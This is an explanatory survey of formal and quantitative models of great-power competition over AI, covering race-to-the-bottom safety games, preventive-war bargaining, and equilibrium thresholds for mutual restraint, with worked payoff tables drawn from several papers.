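# Formal and quantitative models of great power competition over AI and international stability

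## What the models try to connect

Formal and quantitative models of great power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) describe mathematically or numerically how this rivalry affects the chance of war, an international crisis, or a catastrophe caused by AI itself. A great power is a state able to contest the international order alone, and in this literature the term mainly means the United States and China. Some of the models are two-player games with a few symbols. Others are computer simulations, statistical studies of past wars, forecasts, or exercises in which people or language models play out a crisis.

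In most of these models, states compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economic and military tasks that need human thought, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. A state that reaches either before its rival may gain a first-mover advantage in markets, technical standards or arms. It may even gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Analysts disagree about whether AI could confer a lead that large, but a government may act on the belief that it could.

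In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and would stay ahead, and his administration has cited the danger of falling behind as a reason against regulation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) nonetheless find little in China's public conduct that looks like a race to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could start one. Dialogue on safety has not gone far, and they still recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step.

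### Three links

A complete model would connect three effects. Rivalry rewards haste, which makes an AI disaster more likely. AI shifts or obscures the balance of power, which makes war more likely. Tension and fighting then weaken AI safety and the cooperation it depends on, further raising the chance of disaster.

The argument that rivalry rewards haste assumes that a developer who ignores safety can build AGI faster than one who attends to it. A state that fears coming second therefore has a reason to skip tests, move staff off safety research and keep its work secret. These habits raise the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. States may still take these shortcuts when they know the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk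 of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a healthy American lead would give the United States extra time, some of which it could use to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let the lead grow without going to war to stop it. If they are right, judging how racing affects safety also requires a view of how it affects the chance of war.

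In the bargaining theory of war, one cause of war is the commitment problem, in which states cannot bind themselves to a bargain that one of them will later want to break. A state on its way to dominance cannot easily make a credible promise to behave well once it is dominant. Its rival may then prefer preventive war, attacking now because it expects the balance of power to worsen. (A preemptive attack, by contrast, is made by a state that thinks the other side is about to strike.) In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to an American lead in AI. They write that adversaries who feared for their country's survival could view the risk of nuclear escalation as worth taking.

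AI can also obscure the balance of power. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capability, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Two states could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Specialists dispute much of this, including the direction of some of the effects. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state reliably disarm a nuclear rival, because the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that whether AGI can do this may not matter, because leaders act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve. Sarah Kreps sees the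 danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer, whereas Miles Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. A model could at least show which assumptions lead to each of these conclusions.

The evidence that conflict weakens AI safety is the thinnest. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make joint safety research harder and to promote secrecy, and Patell and Guest mention that a threatened government might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) look at smaller wars, including civil and proxy wars, and suggest three ways these could weaken safety. Fighting may push commanders to deploy systems that are not yet safe. A state worn down by a long war may use AI to do the work of missing officials and officers. People may also fail to notice during the fighting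 that a system has begun to misbehave. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang considered these mechanisms too speculative to estimate even roughly.

Rendall and colleagues come closest to a verbal theory of all three links. The three risks in their title are outcomes and do not match the links one for one: a state may lose the race to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of AI altogether. Their argument still covers the links, and it identifies effects that work against each other. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival to prevent it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing governments that the danger is real might therefore lower the risk of losing control and raise the risk of war. They do not estimate the size of either effect, and they concede that the consequences of AGI for international relations seem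 very hard to predict. They also allow that AI might promote peace by easing scarcity, helping to monitor arms control agreements, or letting states make binding promises.

### Stability and the outcomes a model could predict

"Stability" here means strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by attacking first or by rushing to build up its forces. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Rivals can have crisis stability without full strategic stability if they build up weapons for decades but neither sees any gain in using them first. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence a country has in its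 second-strike forces, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

The outcome in a model could be war, a crisis, sabotage, an arms build-up, an AI catastrophe, or an agreement to hold back. A result about one does not carry over to the others. Kempkey and colleagues, for instance, write the danger that smaller wars pose to great power peace as the product of three terms: the destabilising effect of those wars, the baseline rate of great power crises, and the rate at which such crises turn into war. A measure that produced more crises but better ways of ending them would raise the second term and lower the third, yet it would look like a failure in a model of crises alone.

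Sabotage is harder to classify because it can replace war or lead to it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the threat of sabotage could deter a bid for AI dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. In the simplest game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), both states end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if the states cooperated.

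### How a game works

A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their possible choices, the payoff each receives from every combination of choices, and what each player knows when it chooses. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. The payoffs depend on who is ahead, how much the winner gains, and how bad an uncontrolled system would be. The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and lets the harm from losing control exceed 1, so that a state can fear catastrophe more than defeat.

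The outcome of a game can depend on what the players know. Patell and Guest study a rival that cannot observe whether the United States would use an overwhelming advantage against it. The rival has to infer this from costly signals, such as public commitments. A signal fails if an aggressive government would also find it worth sending, and it may fail if American intentions could change after the rival has read it.

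The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The literature relies mostly on two small games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, developed in 1950. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds while its rival does not takes 2 from the rival. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

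| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore build and end at −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. A promise not to build does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

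Now suppose the contest is over AI, and if either state races, the risk of disaster gives each an expected loss of 2. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs in every cell except mutual restraint gives a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

| Coordination game | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

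A state no longer gains by racing when its rival refrains, since racing yields −1 while restraint yields 0. But if the rival races, a state that refrains faces the disaster anyway and also loses the contest, so racing is still the best response to racing.

If *L* is the expected loss from disaster, racing alone yields 1 − *L*, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once *L* exceeds 1. Whether the two states reach it depends on what each expects of the other. If A believes B will refrain with probability *q*, A does better by refraining when *q* is greater than 1/*L*. That threshold is one-half in the table and would be one-quarter with an expected loss of 4. Fear of the disaster and trust in the rival are therefore partial substitutes, but when *L* is below 1, no amount of trust is enough.

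*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws a similar dividing line. Roussel and colleagues find both games in their model. They also find a case in which both states pause, and one in which the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

### Theorems, calibrated simulations and estimates

The claim that A should refrain when *q* exceeds 1/*L* is a theorem. It follows from the payoffs, so no event could refute it, although events could show that the payoffs describe the world badly. It is also not a forecast. When a game has two equilibria, the mathematics alone does not determine which one will occur.

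Calibration means choosing numbers for a model's symbols to match stated targets, which may be judgments rather than measurements. A calibrated simulation then computes what follows from those numbers. In the example, *L* is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. If racing carries a 15 percent chance of disaster, *L* exceeds 1 only when a state puts that loss at more than about 6.7, over three times the 2 that the winner takes. At 5 percent, the loss must exceed 20, ten times the prize. The same theorem can therefore support a pause or a race, depending on a number that nobody has observed.

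Roussel and colleagues use that 15 percent and explain where it comes from. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of the worst outcomes, and earlier surveys put the combined risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Fifteen percent falls among these figures but matches none of them. The respondents were also judging advanced AI in general, not a race between two states. Fifteen percent is a reasonable number to try, but a result that held at 15 percent and failed at 5 would depend more on the choice of number than on the United States and China.

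A statistical estimate instead derives the number from observed cases and comes with a measure of its error. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so small wars provide plenty of cases, but there are few great power wars to study. Kempkey and colleagues put the Cold War rate of escalation from smaller wars to great power war at zero, which requires not counting the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea as a great power war. They add that the risks were real and that leaders managed them, sometimes barely. There is even less evidence for advanced AI. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI names the first years of the Cold War as perhaps the closest historical analogue, which provides only one case.

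A good deal of work falls between calibration and estimation, using equations without firm numbers. Kempkey and colleagues, for example, multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance of escalation, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. They grade these terms in words, on a probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. The grades express confidence that a term would rise or fall, but not the size of the change. They can show readers where to look for evidence, but they don't give a probability of war.

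### Where the gap lies

Several authors have complained of gaps in the literature, though not the same ones. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that scholars of international relations had concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, meaning systems confined to particular tasks, and had neglected AGI. That August, Kempkey and colleagues had objected that research on advanced AI and war dealt almost exclusively with great powers and neglected smaller conflicts. *Great Power Conflict*, another LessWrong post, reported finding almost no writing of any kind on how AI might cause such a conflict. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

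In June 2026, Root called the risks of AGI "not-yet-quantified". *AI Sovereignty*, from the same month, presents what it calls a preliminary qualitative model of strategic competition and leaves quantitative simulation to future work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers indirect evidence that formal models of AI and war are lacking. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its discussion of international security includes one model of a technology race, by Stafford and colleagues, among works that argue mostly in words. None of these authors says outright that such models are lacking.

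There are many models of the race itself. Abraham and colleagues list earlier work on hostility between competitors, what competitors know of each other's progress, rewards and sanctions, and the price of computing power. These models usually predict the chance of an AI disaster or how hard the competitors race. When they include war, they usually treat it as a penalty. Abraham and colleagues combine instability between great powers, misuse and loss of control into one shared penalty, so their game cannot distinguish a policy that prevents wars from one that prevents accidents. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state can win safely, lose safely or meet with catastrophe, but it cannot attack its rival to stop the race.

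The exceptions are recent. In February 2026, Patell and Guest treated American restraint as a way to avert preventive war. Root went further in June, adding to his game of sabotage the "wonder weapons" that AGI might yield, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment. The weapons and strikes made the rivalry less stable, while the accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. Both works are theoretical. They derive what states would do under assumed payoffs and do not estimate how likely war is.

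## Games in which rivals trade safety for speed

Much of the formal work on the AI race builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. The model's players are development teams, but the algebra works equally well for states.

### Capability, safety and enmity

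Each team has a capability *k*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *k* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

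A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins when μ is 10, but it almost entirely determines the winner when μ is close to 0.

Suppose two teams race, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects cancel when *s* = μ/(2*e*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2*e*), which falls to zero once μ reaches 2*e*.

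If each team knows only its own capability, similar reasoning gives *s* = *k*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety rises with capability, so the danger comes from weak winners. If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its capability margin Δ. When the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own at *s* − Δ or lower. It would then get at most *s* − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* by losing, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*.

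Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The paper is best known for the pattern at μ = 2, where disaster becomes more likely with each increase in what the teams know. When capabilities are secret, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability, and the probability of that falls as 1/μ. The row for μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 is an exception to this pattern, although the abstract presents the result as general. The paper itself acknowledges that openness can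 be safer than secrecy when both skill and enmity matter little.

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With μ and *e* both at 1 and capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent. The exception is a race in which capability matters a good deal and each team knows only its own, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

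Enmity is the easiest quantity for policy to change, and lowering it always helps in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study firms that promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the pledge is half the profits, and firms regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls to 62.5 percent of its former level. Firms have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous. However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The commitment problem arises here again, and it would be harder for states to solve because there is no court above them to enforce such a promise.

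### When the racers are states

In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins, although research usually involves some luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the state with the lower score a chance. A state's probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mD*)), where *D* is its lead and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 percent when *m* is 5, and 99 percent when *m* is 50. Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

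The effect of information now depends on *m* as well. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are level. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than secret ones until *m* reaches 6 and more dangerous beyond that. The added danger can still be small. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for these values whether capabilities are public or secret.

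Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a race and secrecy helps near the end. They also warn governments against believing hype about rapid progress, which could make a race seem more decisive than it is. But they were writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at all jobs by 2060. If the race will end much sooner than that, their model implies that secrecy is better. The advice therefore depends on how near the end is, which they admit is difficult to measure.

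They estimate it roughly from how certain officials and scientists sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. The project went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. Fear of a German bomb explains only part of this, because the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war, as the paper acknowledges in a note.

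The missile race of the 1950s is a weaker illustration. The paper uses it to show how secrecy makes a country reckless when it thinks it is behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 Washington discovered that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Yet most of the American build-up, to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after that discovery, when the model would have predicted a calmer race. The number of missiles also does not show how careful either side was with them.

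Two extensions apply more directly to great powers. In the first, the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, and both states take fewer precautions because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. The second assumes that democracies fear disaster more than autocracies do, and finds that a democracy still chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The evidence offered for that assumption concerns military casualties, so applying it to technology is a guess.

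In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

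In this setting, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard that hates its rival and has some chance of winning will gamble on its technology before the technology is safe. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile prefers to wait, and the danger grows if it closes the gap. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile and capable it already is. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading this as advice to manipulate the gap, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

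Safety research can also backfire. In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states deploy it at once. If the chance is above about 20 percent, both wait while one leads, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could raise the overall chance of disaster, although further cuts would lower it. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium, which real governments might not manage.

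The disaster in this model may be an accidental nuclear war, but neither state can attack the other to stop its programme. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), gives more attention to cooperation. It describes a pact, which can sometimes be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Unlike the players in the models above, who calculate their best move, the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) imitate one another. In its simulated population of 100, developers who ignore safety work faster but may lose everything in a setback. When the prize is near, everyone does better by being careful if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the speed of a reckless developer relative to a careful one. But imitation spreads careful behaviour only if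 the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*), because a reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. At *v* = 1.5, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, recklessness spreads and leaves everyone worse off, so regulation would help. Below 33 percent, speed benefits the whole population, and regulation would do harm. Han and colleagues find much the same when a setback also hurts the other racers. However, imitation among 100 developers describes an industry better than it describes two governments that may each get only one attempt.

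### The RAND game

Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice of safety level to two options, baseline or accelerated development, with acceleration coming at the expense of risk reduction. Exactly one of two states will build AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other state receives *B*, which is positive because the other state can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower state still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. The expected payoffs to one of the states are:

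| Own choice | Other state: baseline | Other state: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A state that accelerates against a rival at baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds and loses *c*. Against a rival that is accelerating, it gains the same amount and loses nothing extra, since it would lose *c* anyway. Acceleration is therefore always the best reply to acceleration. If *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the game is a coordination game. If *c* is smaller, acceleration is the best reply to restraint as well, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

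Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The threshold is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With *c* = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| *c* = 1 | State 2: baseline | State 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **State 1: accelerated** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Each state improves its payoff by accelerating, from 6 to 6.6 or from 3.4 to 5, and both end at 5. With *c* = 2 the temptation disappears:

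| *c* = 2 | State 2: baseline | State 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| **State 1: accelerated** | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

A state now loses 0.4 by leaving mutual restraint. Even so, it should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 1.6/*c*, which is 80 percent here and would be 40 percent at *c* = 4. Two states that have only just crossed into a coordination game are likely to go on racing, because neither will be sure enough that the other will hold back.

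### Repeating the game

Governments revise their plans as research proceeds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose in every round whether to accelerate, until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the states collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Each state gets *C* if both stay at baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*.

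Suppose first that each state picks a pace and keeps to it. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, *C* has to exceed *F* by about 0.07. This margin is small, but it requires a state to earn more in the meantime by holding back than by pulling ahead of a cautious rival. It is more natural to assume that faster development brings earlier products and higher returns. If *F* exceeds *C* by only 0.1 per round, restraint holds only if the cost *c* is above 2.5, compared with 1.6 in the single game.

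Restraint is easier if states can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The report's condition for cooperation rearranges to

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*) × 1.6. With *p* = 0.9, *c* need only exceed 0.16, so the states can sustain restraint at *c* = 1, where the single game was a prisoner's dilemma. A state that breaks the deal gets a head start of one round, during which AGI will probably not arrive, and then faces the full risk of a permanent race.

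A round in this version lasts as long as a state can accelerate before its rival notices and reacts. Good verification shortens the round, so AGI is less likely to arrive during the head start, and restraint requires less fear of disaster. The deal also depends on interim returns. If mutual acceleration earns each state 0.2 more per round than mutual restraint, and accelerating alone earns at least as much, restraint fails at *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9. If both states know in advance which round will be the last, each will accelerate in that round. A promise to hold back in the round before is then worthless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

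### What the shared cost contains

The game assumes that one accelerating state creates as much danger as two, so acceleration is always the best reply to acceleration. Suppose instead that the second state to accelerate lowered both states' payoffs further. With the numbers above, a reduction of more than 1.6 would make staying at baseline the better reply to an accelerating rival. The RAND report lists this change as a possible extension. It could alter the policy conclusion, since a cautious government would then have a reason to stay cautious even if its rival accelerated.

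The states must also agree about *c*. If one government estimates it at 2 and the other at 1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, expecting this, will accelerate too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to stop them from racing.

The treatment of war is a more serious problem. Since *c* covers war as well as misuse and loss of control, the states pay for war only when AGI arrives, and only if at least one of them accelerated. Neither can therefore choose war, and no war can break out while the race is still on, although that is when a state that expects to lose would have most reason to attack. (Root's sabotage game does let states act against each other's programmes.)

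*c* also falls to zero when both states show restraint. But even if both stay at baseline, one still builds AGI first and receives 10, while the other receives 2. A state that fears domination has much the same reason to attack a careful winner as a hasty one. If so, the risk of war belongs in all four cells of the table, and it would not affect how fast either state chooses to go.

This can change the type of game. Suppose that *c* = 2 consists of 1 for loss of control and 1 for war. If the cost of war applies in every cell, only 1 is left to discourage acceleration, which is below the threshold of 1.6, so the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Acceleration may also add to the danger of war, for instance by giving diplomats less time. The cost of that added danger belongs in *c*, but the game gives no way to estimate it. A bigger gap between *A* and *B* should raise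 both the temptation to race and the temptation to attack, but the payoffs include only the first.

### Dilemma or problem of trust

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to people who think an agreement to stop is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. In his view, deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

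In the post's own game, a much lower chance of doom is enough for a stable agreement. Let *d* be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If neither state builds, nothing changes. A state that builds alone wins with probability 1 − *d* and brings doom on everyone with probability *d*. It prefers to hold back if *d* times the loss from doom exceeds 1 − *d* times the gain from winning. If doom is as bad as winning is good, *d* has to exceed 50 percent, as Ash said. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

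The harm from losing to the rival does not affect this threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is holding back, but it does affect how much trust is needed. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as losing and *d* is 15 percent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will. Ash's worry about a secret breakthrough therefore still applies as a problem of trust, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

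The title overstates the argument, since the same game is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is low enough. One reader also suggested that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm from doom, at least to someone who hopes that superintelligence will prevent their own death from ageing. The author replied that government leaders, unlike some heads of AI companies, are probably not thinking about life extension. The disagreement is therefore largely about what leaders believe and value, which game theory takes as given.

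Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a state must fear losing control before it prefers to pause. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a risk of disaster *r*, which they set at 15 percent. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing if both pause, and let σ measure technological uncertainty, with higher values leaving more to luck. Pausing is the best reply to a pause if the cost of losing control is at least

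(*W*/*r*) × (1 − exp(−*r*/σ)) × ℓ − 1.

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even while its rival raced. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these costs, in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, *r* = 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2, *r* = 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
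| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1, *r* = 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, *r* = 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, two states that put the cost below 1.6 will both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes a pause easier. Lowering the risk to 5 percent nearly doubles the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable. This understates the effect of lower risk, because in the model a state that takes a third of the risk also gains only a third of the speed. If racing brought the full gain in speed at a 5 percent risk, the cost would have to reach 6.8 for a mutual pause to be stable.

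When one state is ahead, the two states stop racing at different levels of cost. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the capability lead is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does once the cost exceeds about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. A clear lead may therefore make the leader more careful but also make an agreement harder for the laggard to accept.

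The term "moratorium" overstates what the model shows. If both states pause, one still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk, leaving the loser with 1 − *W*. The states are choosing perfect safety over speed, so the result does not show that they would give up superintelligence or delay it for long. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger, and a government that doubted this would have less reason to pause.

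Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and that a moratorium in states' own interest may be closer than most people assume. They cite an open letter of 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a prohibition.)

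Most of this evidence is from 2023, before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the White House's action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI. The pause holds only if both governments fear losing control, and these polls of the American public are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

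## Models of when to deploy under a shared risk of catastrophe

In most of the games described so far, a state chooses once how careful to be. A government with a powerful but poorly understood AI system could also keep testing it and decide again later, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In the standard economics of irreversible investment, uncertainty is a reason to wait, because waiting may save a firm from an expensive mistake. This reason to wait is weaker when a rival could take the prize in the meantime, and weaker still when the rival's mistake would ruin both sides. Recent models differ on whether a larger shared catastrophe would make either side more careful in that situation.

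### A race in which the size of the catastrophe does not matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. ("Preemption" in the title means deploying first, not a military strike.) The first state to deploy pays a cost *I* that it cannot recover, and the race ends. If the AGI is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the second state gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, each state suffers ruin at a cost *D*. The chance that it is safe, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

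π = 1 − exp(−λτ)

Here λ is the rate of learning. At 0.2 a year, π reaches 80 percent after about eight years. The expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The cost of ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both, because a state that loses the race does not escape the disaster. Tan then looks for the value of AGI at which a state is indifferent between the two positions. The ruin terms cancel, which leaves

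*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Above this value a state would rather deploy than come second, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only above a different value,

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Between the two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second. A planner who cared about both states would count the ruin twice and wait until *V* reached (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1, π is 80 percent and the winner takes everything, the thresholds are:

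| Cost of ruin *D* | Being first beats being second | Being first breaks even | The two states together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| **100** | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
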